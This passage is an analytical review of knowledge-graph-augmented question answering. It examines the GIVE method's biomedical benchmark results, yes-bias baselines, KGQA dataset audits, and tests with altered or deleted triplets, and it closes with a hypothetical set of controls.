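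He et al. consider such gaps normal in science, because experts have to build specialist graphs by hand and keep them up to date, which is expensive.

### From a question to candidate links

One of their examples is the question "Is melatonin effective for insomnia?" Suppose the graph has no node for melatonin or insomnia, only broad categories such as hormone and mental disorder. GIVE then tries to fill in the top link of this diagram:

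```
melatonin ----effective for?----> insomnia
    |                                 |
   is a                              is a
    |                                 |
    v                                 v
 hormone --------affects-------> mental disorder
```

1. The model picks out the important entities, melatonin and insomnia, and the relation, "effective for".
2. A small separate network, the encoder, turns each name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for names of similar meaning. The program uses these to find the closest graph nodes. If it adds one node per entity, the groups are {melatonin, hormone} and {insomnia, mental disorder}.
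3. The model describes the link between each entity and its new neighbour in a few words. Here it writes "is a" both times.
4. The program collects relations that might join the two groups. It takes "effective for" from the question and adds every relation that the graph has between a member of one group and a member of the other. Suppose the graph links hormone to mental disorder by "affects", "causes" and "complicates". That makes four candidates.
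5. The program lists all two-link paths between the groups, and the model picks the most helpful one. If it picks hormone → affects → cell function → affects → mental disorder, the middle node gets a group of its own, such as {cell function, organ function}.
6. The program accepts every link that the graph already has. For each of the others, the model reads a statement such as "Melatonin causes insomnia" and answers yes, no or maybe. After a yes, the program keeps the triplet. After a no, it keeps the negated triplet (melatonin, not causes, insomnia). After a maybe, it drops the link. The model can also suggest a relation of its own for a pair of concepts.
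7. The model answers the question from the triplets it accepted, revises its answer after reading the negated triplets, and revises it again after reading the graph's own triplets.

Judging the links takes most of the calls to the model. With m groups of n concepts each and r candidate relations between any two groups, the number of checks is

m(m − 1)/2 × n² × r

Three groups of two concepts and four relations give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possible links, minus any the graph already has. The paper gives the order of growth as rm²n², which comes to 144 here because it also counts the reverse direction and each group paired with itself. Adding a third concept to each group raises the 48 to 108.

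The average biomedical question in He and colleagues' tests had about three groups. With one added node per group, GIVE took 34 seconds for a PubMedQA question, compared with 16 for Think-on-Graph. With two added nodes, it took 104 seconds. This is about three times as long, more than the formula predicts, probably because larger groups also have more relations between them. Batching all four relations between two concepts into one prompt would reduce the 48 calls to 12.

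If the model judged 90% of links correctly, it would get about five of the 48 verdicts wrong on average, and its chance of getting all of them right would be under 1%. Dropping the "maybe" verdicts should remove some of these errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not guaranteed to tell true links from false ones, and that its ability to do so depends on its size and how much it has learned about the field.

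### What the graph can settle

One of the 48 statements is "Melatonin is effective for insomnia", because the groups include the question's entities and the candidate relations include the question's relation. So GIVE presents the original question to the model as a true-or-false statement, and if the model answers yes, GIVE includes that answer in the prompt for the final stage.

The model also judges each statement without seeing the graph link that suggested it. The checking prompt that He and colleagues print contains only an instruction and a statement, "Injury or poisoning is the result of organism function", followed by "Is it true?" Their formula for the whole method has the same structure:

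p(answer | question, G) = p(N, R | question, G) × p(T | question, N, R) × p(answer | question, T)

G is the graph, N the groups, R the candidate relations and T the resulting triplets. The middle factor is not conditioned on G. Apart from the triplets the program copies directly, the graph affects T only through the names of concepts and relations.

This analogy supports insulin as a treatment for schizophrenia just as well as it supports melatonin for insomnia. Insulin is also a hormone and schizophrenia is also a mental disorder, so GIVE would probably find the same nodes and links for both pairs. Doctors did once use insulin-induced comas to treat schizophrenia, but they abandoned the practice. To accept the melatonin claim and reject the insulin one, the model has to use its own knowledge.

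More specific nodes would give better evidence. For example, the drug ramelteon acts on the same receptors as melatonin, so a triplet linking ramelteon to insomnia by "treats" would be a reason to think that melatonin might help too, but not that insulin would. However, GIVE would have to show the model that triplet when the model judges the link between melatonin and insomnia.

With broad categories, the graph probably works mostly as a cue. Words like "hormone" and "cell function" may help the model recall what it has read about melatonin, as related facts did in the factual priming experiments. But they can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as Tomas Reye's birthday.

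### Four models and a 135-node graph

The biomedical tests used a small graph drawn from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. It has 135 nodes and 5,877 links, or roughly one link for every three ordered pairs of nodes. Its nodes are well connected, although He and colleagues call the graph very sparse. The graph lacks detail because its nodes are categories such as "steroid", "invertebrate" and "injury or poisoning".

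They tested GIVE on three sets of questions:

- PubMedQA asks research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe.
- BioASQ contains questions that biomedical experts wrote, and the researchers used the yes/no ones.
- ProcessBank has multiple-choice questions about biological processes.

Each set normally comes with a text or an expert's explanation that helps answer the question. He and colleagues removed these to make the questions hard to answer without further reasoning.

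They compared GIVE with four other methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. "Retrieved triplets" means ordinary RAG, where a text search picks the triplets. Every method saw the same worked examples. These are the accuracies in percent, with the answer from GIVE's last stage in the final column:

| Test | Model | Unaided | Chain of thought | Retrieved triplets | Think-on-Graph | GIVE |
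| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 53.6 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 19.1 | 43.4 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 23.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| BioASQ | GPT-3.5 | 43.5 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 18.0 | 88.2 |
| BioASQ | GPT-4 | 88.2 | 80.4 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 87.8 |
| BioASQ | GPT-4o-mini | 88.7 | 79.3 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 81.9 |
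| BioASQ | Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0 | 91.3 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 92.6 |
| ProcessBank | GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
| ProcessBank | GPT-4 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| ProcessBank | GPT-4o-mini | 79.4 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| ProcessBank | Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 86.4 |

GIVE did better than both the unaided model and chain of thought in ten of the twelve rows, all except GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini on BioASQ. The paper's summary of gains looks better than this because it takes the best of GIVE's three answers on each test.

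The most striking result is GPT-3.5 on BioASQ, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 88.2%. He and colleagues cite it as evidence that GIVE lets models solve problems beyond their training data. That is doubtful, since GPT-4 scored 88.2% with no help at all. (The text of the 2024 version says that GPT-3.5 with GIVE beat GPT-4 by 11.4 points on BioASQ, but the table shows a tie. The 11.4 points are the difference on PubMedQA.)

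The way BioASQ's experts choose questions is another reason for doubt. According to *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), the experts avoid controversial questions and aim for ones on which a literature search finds between 10 and 60 articles. GIVE's questions come from the second to fourth rounds, the last of which was in 2016, so the answers had been in print for years before GPT-3.5 was trained, often in several articles. They are quite unlike the rare facts that He and colleagues built GIVE for.

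### Compared with always answering "yes"

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) reports that the answer is yes for 55.2% of its expert-labelled questions, no for 33.8% and maybe for 11.0%. A program that always answered yes would score 55.2%. If He and colleagues' questions have the same mix, GPT-3.5 with GIVE (53.6%) did slightly worse than that program, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Llama 3.1 did better by about one point at most, or five questions on the standard 500-question test set.

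The scores are low because the questions make little sense without their abstracts. One asks whether statins given before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract reports that 16% of one hospital's patients developed it with statins and 33% without. Jin and colleagues found that 96.5% of the 200 questions they examined required reasoning about numbers like these. A person who read the abstract without its conclusion got 78.0% right. A model without the abstract can only guess what one study found, and a graph of 135 categories doesn't contain the result.

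Without the abstracts, "maybe" is often the honest answer to a PubMedQA question, but it is correct only 11% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.7% on BioASQ but 23.4% on PubMedQA, probably because it often declined to guess. Researchers still use the questions without abstracts. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses them to test whether a system can find the relevant literature, which is reasonable if the system can search medical papers.

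For BioASQ the comparison is harder, because Krithara and colleagues don't give the share of questions with the answer yes. Two things suggest that it is well above half. From the sixth round, the organisers replaced accuracy with macro F1 as the official score for yes/no questions. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a system that never answers no gets an F1 of zero for that answer. On PubMedQA, always answering yes gives an accuracy of 55.2% but a macro F1 of only 24%. *Unsupervised Pre-training for Biomedical Question Answering* (2020) also describes a BioASQ system whose developers paired questions with random passages to make extra "no" examples, because the answers were unbalanced.

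If the answer to 88% of the BioASQ questions is yes, a program that always answers yes would match GPT-3.5 with GIVE. The best GIVE scores for the four models range from 88.2% to 92.6%, a narrow range for models of such different ability. The models may all know about the same number of answers, or they may all be answering yes most of the time. Counting each model's yes and no answers would show which explanation is right.

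GPT-3.5's starting accuracy of 43.5% is also suspicious, because random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. The prompt that He and colleagues print, which contains a PubMedQA question, allows yes, no and maybe. If they used the same wording for BioASQ, every "maybe" was a wrong answer, and part of the rise to 88.2% could come from GPT-3.5 no longer answering "maybe".

The paper's worked example shows such a change. A PubMedQA question asks whether the anatomy of the aortic arch influences the severity of a traumatic injury to the aorta. The model answered "maybe" after the first set of triplets and changed to "yes" after the negated ones. It reasoned that steroids, experimental models of disease and other listed factors do not cause the severity, so the anatomy may well influence it. That doesn't follow, and another negated triplet, that the aortic arch does not influence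 injury or poisoning, is if anything evidence against "yes". The model kept this answer after it received the graph's own triplets.

ProcessBank is the best evidence that GIVE helps, since a model can't answer yes to every question there. With GIVE, all four models beat their best unaided or chain-of-thought score by 1.0 to 17.9 points. GIVE also beat the better of the two retrieval methods, by 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and by 0.5 to 2.0 points for the other models.

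### Why retrieved triplets lowered GPT-4's score

Putting retrieved triplets in the prompt cut GPT-4's accuracy on BioASQ from 88.2% to 24.3%. He and colleagues conclude that the triplets were irrelevant and misleading, especially to a model that already knew the answers. The triplets were certainly poor. For the question about the aorta, the graph contains facts such as (steroid, causes, injury or poisoning).

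The prompts suggest a more specific explanation, that GPT-4 may have followed its instructions rather than been misled. Without retrieval, it was told to answer "based on your own knowledge". With retrieval, it was told to answer "based on the retrieved textual knowledge". Both prompts allowed "maybe", and a model following the second prompt should give that answer when the triplets are irrelevant to the question, but BioASQ never accepts it.

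Several of the scores fit this explanation. With retrieved triplets, GPT-3.5 scored 13.4% on PubMedQA and GPT-4o-mini 15.2%, not far above the 11% that a model would get by always answering "maybe". On ProcessBank, which uses the same graph but has no "maybe" option, retrieval never lowered a model's score by more than one point compared with no help, and it raised GPT-4's by 14 points. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 lost between 0.5 and 2.1 points with either retrieval method.

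The instruction can't be the only cause, however, because the Think-on-Graph prompt told the model to use the triplets "and your knowledge", and GPT-4 did even worse with it, at 15.4%. The worked examples may have contributed. For the retrieval methods, He and colleagues included the correct reasoning for each example, which may have taught the models to argue from triplets even when they were useless. A model could also have answered "no" when it found no supporting link. The printed retrieval example for the aorta question ends in "no", and the one for Think-on-Graph ends in "maybe".

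GPT-4 still had the knowledge behind its 88.2% score, but the triplets and the prompt, whatever the share of each, changed which answers it gave. Anyone connecting a small graph to a strong model should therefore tell the model to ignore triplets that don't bear on the question, and check how often it answers "maybe" with and without them.

### How much the graph contributes

GIVE's three answers allow a rough accounting, because the graph's own triplets appear in the prompt only for the last one. These are the accuracies of the GPT models on the two yes/no sets:

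| Test | Model | Accepted links only | Plus negated links | Plus the graph's triplets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 44.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 26.0 | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| BioASQ | GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| BioASQ | GPT-4 | 90.0 | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| BioASQ | GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5 gained 39.1 of its 44.7 points on BioASQ before it received any triplets from the graph. Across the four models and three tests, adding the graph's triplets raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. The effect ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 7.2, both for GPT-4. The negated links helped GPT-3.5 but lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 8 or 9 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. He and colleagues recommend the last stage as the most consistent, which is true for GPT-3.5 but less clear for the other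 models.

The graph also supplies very little of the triplet text in the final prompt. In a sample of 100 questions per test, with one added node per group, the graph's share was 5% for PubMedQA (16 of about 315 words), 7% for BioASQ and 2% for ProcessBank. The model wrote or approved the rest.

The share is close to zero for everyday knowledge. He and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA with ConceptNet, a general graph of 844,158 nodes and about 2.1 million links, and with random samples of its links. GIVE scored 74.7% with the full graph, 73.8% with half the links and 73.5% with a tenth, compared with 72.2% for chain of thought. The researchers take this as a sign that GIVE works with both sparse and dense graphs.

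But in the smaller sample of 100 questions, the prompts contained an average of only 0.5 words from the graph's triplets, even with the full graph. A triplet takes at least three words, so at most one question in six had a triplet in its prompt. GIVE rarely used the graph's links, so its score barely depended on how many there were. The node names may still have helped.

The clearest sign that the added nodes helped comes from varying their number. He and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the biomedical datasets with zero to three added nodes per group. With zero, the model judges links only between the question's own entities, so this run serves as a control for self-questioning. On every test, accuracy rose with the first and second added nodes, then fell with the third. They think the third node was often unrelated to the question, because a graph of 135 categories has few close matches.

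This shows that something about the added nodes helps, but not that the links between them help. A fair check would add random nodes, like the unrelated hints in the FlyBy experiments, or related words the model generates on its own.

He and colleagues also found that GIVE was most accurate on questions for which the graph supplied a larger share of the triplets. They take this as evidence that expert knowledge drives the gains, but these questions could also be easier. The number of triplets the model writes itself grows quickly with the number of entities in a question, so a high share from the graph may only mean that the question is short and about common topics. Comparing GIVE with the unaided model on the same questions would separate the two explanations, as would deleting the graph's triplets from those prompts to see whether accuracy falls.

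Adding one worked example to the prompt improved results a lot, but adding more helped little. A small encoder for finding similar nodes did better than one five times its size, by 8% in GIVE's last stage, so the method doesn't need a large encoder.

### Clues or finished answers

On their conference slides, He and colleagues argue from these results that retrieval should look for patterns or clues that a model can reason from, instead of trying to match the correct answer. In the paper they write, "Get inspired, do not recite." They reason that a specialist graph rarely contains the exact answer, and that giving a model a few loosely related facts as if they were the answer does harm.

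Both reasons are sound within limits. A graph that has only categories can provide only clues, and the experiment with added nodes suggests that clues can be useful. But they help only a model that already knows most of what it needs. When the graph contains the answer, looking it up is faster and more reliable than judging 48 candidate links. GIVE copies links from the graph whenever it finds them, so lookup and inference can work together in practice.

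The clue approach also makes answers harder to check. He and colleagues call GIVE's reasoning fully interpretable because every triplet can be read, but most of these triplets, unlike those on a Think-on-Graph path, have no source except the model's own yes-or-no judgment. The final prompt labels which triplets come from the model's own knowledge and which come from an expert knowledge base. Showing users the same labels would make a system easier to trust.

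He et al. also suggest using GIVE's triplets as training data for other models. Without an independent check, those models would train on the original model's guesses, including the wrong ones.

A test of real inference would need facts that the model can't have memorized. One could delete triplets from a detailed drug graph, replace every name with an invented one, as Chain-of-Knowledge did, and measure how many of the deleted links the system recovers. The published version of GIVE would probably do badly, because its checking prompt doesn't show the model the related links, which would be its only evidence when the names are invented.

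## Auditing the question-answering tests

Most of the graph systems described so far report scores on WebQSP and CWQ. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples of both by hand and judged only about half of the questions and answers correct. Even a test without such errors can mislead, because a model that already knows an answer gets the same credit as one that found it in the graph.

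### Faults in the questions and answers

Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets and found 57% correct on average. The share was 52% for WebQSP, 49% for CWQ and 30% for GrailQA. Most samples had only 60 questions, so the figure for a single set could easily be 12 points off. They found several kinds of fault:

- Some answers are wrong. WebQSP's answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005".
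- Some are out of date. The listed president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- Some are incomplete. A question that fits many American actresses accepts only Lindsay Lohan.
- Some questions are ambiguous or have no factual answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living (which George Wilson?) or what to do in Atlanta today with kids.
- Some are too easy. In FreeBaseQA, 99% of the sampled answers were correct, but GPT-4o got 90% of the questions right without a graph.

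Exact-match scoring adds errors of its own. WebQSP's name for Australia's currency is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong.

KG-Reasoner scored 93% on WebQSP. If the audit's sample is typical, it must have matched the listed answer on at least 41 of every 48 faulty questions. Some of those matches are fair, since an incomplete list can still include the answer a system gives. Others probably happened because the system and the test both took their facts from Freebase, which closed in 2016. Outdated answers therefore favour graph systems that read Freebase over closed-book models, which get no credit for naming the current president instead of Humala.

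The scoring code can also be more generous than the papers suggest. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that several papers describe Hits@1 as a check on the top-ranked answer, but their code only checks whether a correct answer appears in the output.

### A replacement test

Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata. A program starts from a well-known entity and collects about 15 of its neighbours. GPT-4.1 judges whether the resulting triplets support a question of at least two hops, and if not, chooses which nodes to expand next. Once they do, it writes the question, the answer, the triplets needed and a formal query. The program keeps the question only if the query returns the same answer from Wikidata.

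If the answers differ, a smaller model may rewrite the query up to three times. This weakens the check a little, because the model could adjust the query to fit a wrong answer. Still, 289 of 300 sampled questions were correct. Of the 15,451 generated questions, 10,787 passed the filter.

These are the accuracies when a language model judges whether answers mean the same thing:

| Model | Closed-book | With a graph system | Given exactly the triplets needed |
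| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3 | 27.3 (Reasoning on Graphs) | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 59.9 (Think-on-Graph) | 84.9 |

Think-on-Graph raised GPT-4o's score by less than a fifth as much as giving it the right triplets would have. GPT-4.1 scored 57.0 without a graph, so switching to the newer model raised the score about half as much as adding the graph search did.

### Answers from memory

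On older tests, memory can account for even more of the score. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 13B with and without a graph in *Human Cognition Inspired RAG with Knowledge Graph for Complex Problem Solving*. On WebQSP, the model gave the exact answer to 51.6% of questions with a chain of thought alone, 48.1% when they added triplets to the prompt, and 57.4% with Think-on-Graph. Memory could therefore explain up to nine-tenths of Think-on-Graph's score. On CWQ, the corresponding scores were 32.7%, 37.6% and 49.1%, so the graph clearly helped more there.

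Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, tested models on questions for which the retrieved material lacked some of the necessary evidence. Without a graph, models still got 35% of these right on HotpotQA's two-step questions, 58% on questions spanning several scientific papers and none on a set built from PubLayNet. They call this score a floor set by the model's own knowledge. Some of the correct answers may instead have come from the remaining evidence, but the range shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of questions.

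*RePCS* (2025) looks for memorised answers one question at a time. It runs the model with and without the retrieved text and measures how much the probabilities change:

Z = Σ P(with) × ln [P(with) / P(without)]

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% without the text and 95% with it, Z is about 0.02, treating the answer as a single choice, and the method flags the answer as probably memorised. For Tomas Reye's birthday, a rise from 1/365 to 95% gives a Z of about 5.4. A low Z doesn't mean that the answer is wrong or that the text was irrelevant, since even a good document changes the probabilities little when the model already knows what it contains.

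*Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) uses instructions to separate retrieved evidence from the model's own knowledge. In one mode the model must refuse to answer if the evidence is insufficient, and in the other it may use what it already knows. This distinction is useful, but telling a model to ignore a fact doesn't guarantee that the fact won't influence its answer.

### Altered triplets

Changing a triplet tests the graph's influence more directly. If the graph lists Cupertino's time zone as Mountain Time, a model that answers "Mountain Time" has followed the graph, while one that answers "Pacific Time" has relied on its weights.

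In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro (2026) made four altered versions of WebQSP's graph, with changes ranging from slight to comical to incomprehensible. Graph-constrained Reasoning, which lets a model write only paths that exist in the graph, followed the altered facts more often than Reasoning on Graphs did. Think-on-Graph often failed to produce a usable path. Even the best system followed the graph only part of the time, and less often as the changes grew stranger.

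Rejecting an absurd triplet is sensible, so a model's low agreement with the comical version isn't necessarily a fault. Slight changes better test whether the graph controls the answer, because little besides the model's own memory would lead it to reject them.

The thesis adapts an earlier test called ClashEval, which used altered documents. According to Dell'Oro, when GPT-4o knew the right answer, an altered document led it to a wrong one 31.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. When the models started with a wrong answer and got a correct document, GPT-4o still gave a wrong answer 4.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 5.7% of the time.

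### Deleted triplets

In *Generate-on-Graph*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the graph lacks facts that a question needs. They took 1,000 questions from each of WebQSP and CWQ and deleted each needed triplet with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, along with every other link between the same two entities.

Generate-on-Graph lets the model fill gaps in the graph. For a question about the time zone of Apple's headquarters, it searches the graph and finds Cupertino, but the time zone is missing. It then picks out related triplets, such as (Cupertino, located in, California), and asks the model to write the missing triplet several times. The model checks these attempts and keeps the most plausible. Unlike GIVE, Generate-on-Graph shows the model the related triplets while it fills the gap.

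These are the Hits@1 scores on CWQ with the full graph and at the 40% deletion rate:

| System | Model | Full graph | 40% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, no graph | GPT-3.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Several chains and a majority vote, no graph | GPT-3.5 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-3.5 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Generate-on-Graph | GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| Generate-on-Graph, no graph | GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
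| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 71.0 | 56.1 |
| Generate-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 |

With GPT-3.5, Think-on-Graph on the damaged graph did worse than a single chain of thought with no graph. Generate-on-Graph did better than the single chain but slightly worse than a majority vote over several chains. With GPT-4, Generate-on-Graph beat its own no-graph version by about five points. But when each needed triplet had an 80% chance of deletion, Generate-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 scored 34.4, below the single chain of thought.

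Writing missing triplets accounts for little of the method's lead. With Qwen-1.5-72B, this raised accuracy on the damaged graph from 48.6% to 50.6%, so the rest of the lead probably comes from a better search. The damage is also milder than it sounds, because at the 40% removal rate, both triplets remain 36% of the time for a question that needs two (0.6 × 0.6).

A filled-in triplet needs checking even when the final answer is right. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reuses these damaged graphs and compares each new triplet with the deleted one. It separately checks whether a Wikipedia passage supports the new triplet, since a model can guess a true fact without a source.

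### Leaving enough to infer from

Random deletion may also leave too little in the graph to work out the answer. The BRINK test by Zhou and colleagues deletes a triplet only if a rule can recover it from other triplets. For example, it removes the link from the Lumia 610 phone to the Nokia Rise series but keeps the facts that the Lumia 620 followed the 610 and belongs to that series. The rules come from counting patterns of links in the graph, as in Chain-of-Knowledge.

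A rule qualifies if it holds in at least 30% of cases, so a careful reasoner might still decline to draw the conclusion. But that figure understates how reliable the rules are, because a case counts as a failure whenever the conclusion is missing from the graph, even if it is true.

Most systems had trouble recovering the deleted facts, but those trained on graph questions, such as Reasoning on Graphs, did better than untrained ones. Scores were much higher when entities had their real names instead of numbers, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the systems had memorised answers.

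The position of the missing link matters too. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k and deleted up to 30% of the links in each question's small graph. Here are the F1 points that each system lost, with negative numbers for gains:

| System | F1 with full graph | Lost: random links | Lost: links near the question's entity | Lost: links near the answer |
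| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with triplets in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| NSM, a trained graph-question model | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |

The links deleted near the question's entity weren't directly connected to the answer, so some of them were distractions, and NSM scored much higher without them. Removing links near the answer lowered the scores of all 13 systems by 10 to 21 points.

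Generate-on-Graph was built for incomplete graphs, but when links near the answer were missing, its score fell more than Think-on-Graph's and ended up six points lower. Wang and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, which may be too small to contain the facts needed to fill the gaps.

*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) adds a subtler kind of damage by stripping dates and places from triplets. The damaged graph may still record that Reye coached Lind, but not when.

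### Graphs compared with text

A graph may not be needed if the same facts are available as ordinary text. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared text and graph retrieval with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini built each graph from the same documents that the text system searched. HippoRAG2 uses the graph only to find passages, then gives the model the original text. The last column shows a system that retrieves summaries of large clusters of the graph.

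| Type of question | Text search | HippoRAG2 | Triplets only | Cluster summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single facts (Natural Questions, F1) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 | 54.5 |
| Two-step (HotpotQA, F1) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| Comparisons (accuracy) | 57.6 | 58.4 | 22.6 | 64.0 |
| Time (accuracy) | 30.7 | 49.9 | 18.7 | 53.3 |
| No answer in the documents (accuracy) | 96.0 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 19.3 |

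Text was best for single facts, and the graph helped most on questions about time. Cluster summaries did very badly on questions where the correct response was that the documents had no answer. Triplets alone did badly on every other type of question, partly because only about 66% of the answers were in the graphs. These results are little evidence of how well a graph built by hand by experts would work, because it may hold facts that no available document states.

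*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) also found that text search was better on simple questions, retrieving 83% of the needed evidence in a collection of novels, and that graphs became more useful as questions grew more complex. But graphs aren't always better for multi-step questions. In tests on long conversations, *Selective Forgetting* (2026) reports that text search beat a graph both on questions about one session (93% against 77% for things the user had said) and on questions spanning several sessions (44% against 40%).

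Adding a graph to text search can help and hurt on the same test. In Jonah and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, graph retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 44% when evidence was missing, but lowered it from 98% to 91% when the evidence was complete.

Retrieved procedures raise a similar problem. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphGym, a benchmark of 202 tasks such as finding shortest paths. It tests algorithms that run on graphs, not facts stored in them. When models wrote code, retrieved descriptions of algorithms helped mainly on classical problems stated in graph terms. When the problem was hidden in a real-world story, the descriptions could lead the model to the wrong algorithm. On average, retrieval lowered coding scores. It improved scores when models reasoned in text, except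 on open-ended problems told as stories.

### A set of controls

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer the same 1,000 questions using a knowledge graph and score 72%. Their developers then run four controls: no graph, triplets taken from another question, altered triplets, and a graph without the needed triplets. The instructions stay the same in every run, including whether the model may answer "I don't know".

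| What the model receives | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full graph | 72% | 72% |
| No graph (closed-book) | 24% | 66% |
| Unrelated triplets | 21% | 67% |
| Altered triplets: gives the true answer | 4% | 47% |
| Altered triplets: gives the altered answer | 63% | 19% |
| Needed triplets deleted | 25% | 69% |

The graph added 48 points for A and only six for B, which already knew most of the answers. The unrelated triplets, like the unrelated hints in the FlyBy experiments, show what extra text does by itself. Here they cost A three points and changed B's score by one, so the gains came almost entirely from the content of the right triplets. (A yes/no test would need another row, for always answering "yes".)

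The altered triplets show what a mistake in the graph would cost. With correct triplets, B gains six points over its closed-book score, and with wrong ones it loses 19. If a share e of the needed triplets is wrong, B breaks even when

6 × (1 − e) = 19 × e

which gives e = 24%. If more than about a quarter of the triplets are wrong, B is better off without the graph. A gains 48 points from correct triplets and loses 20 from wrong ones, so the graph is worth using until about 71% of them are wrong. The calculation assumes that real errors look about as plausible as the altered triplets.

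With the needed triplets deleted, A falls back to roughly its closed-book score. It looks facts up but doesn't infer missing ones. B's three-point gain over its closed-book score is harder to interpret. If the remaining links corrected 65 wrong answers and made 35 right answers wrong, the net gain of 30 is three times its standard error, which is about √(65 + 35) = 10. If they corrected 165 and made 135 wrong, the net gain is the same, but the standard error is about 17 and the gain could easily be due to chance. The developers should publish both of these counts along with the two percentages.

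Even a reliable gain could mean either that B inferred the missing fact or that the remaining links helped B remember it. As with GIVE, repeating the closed-book and deleted-triplet runs with invented names would distinguish these explanations.
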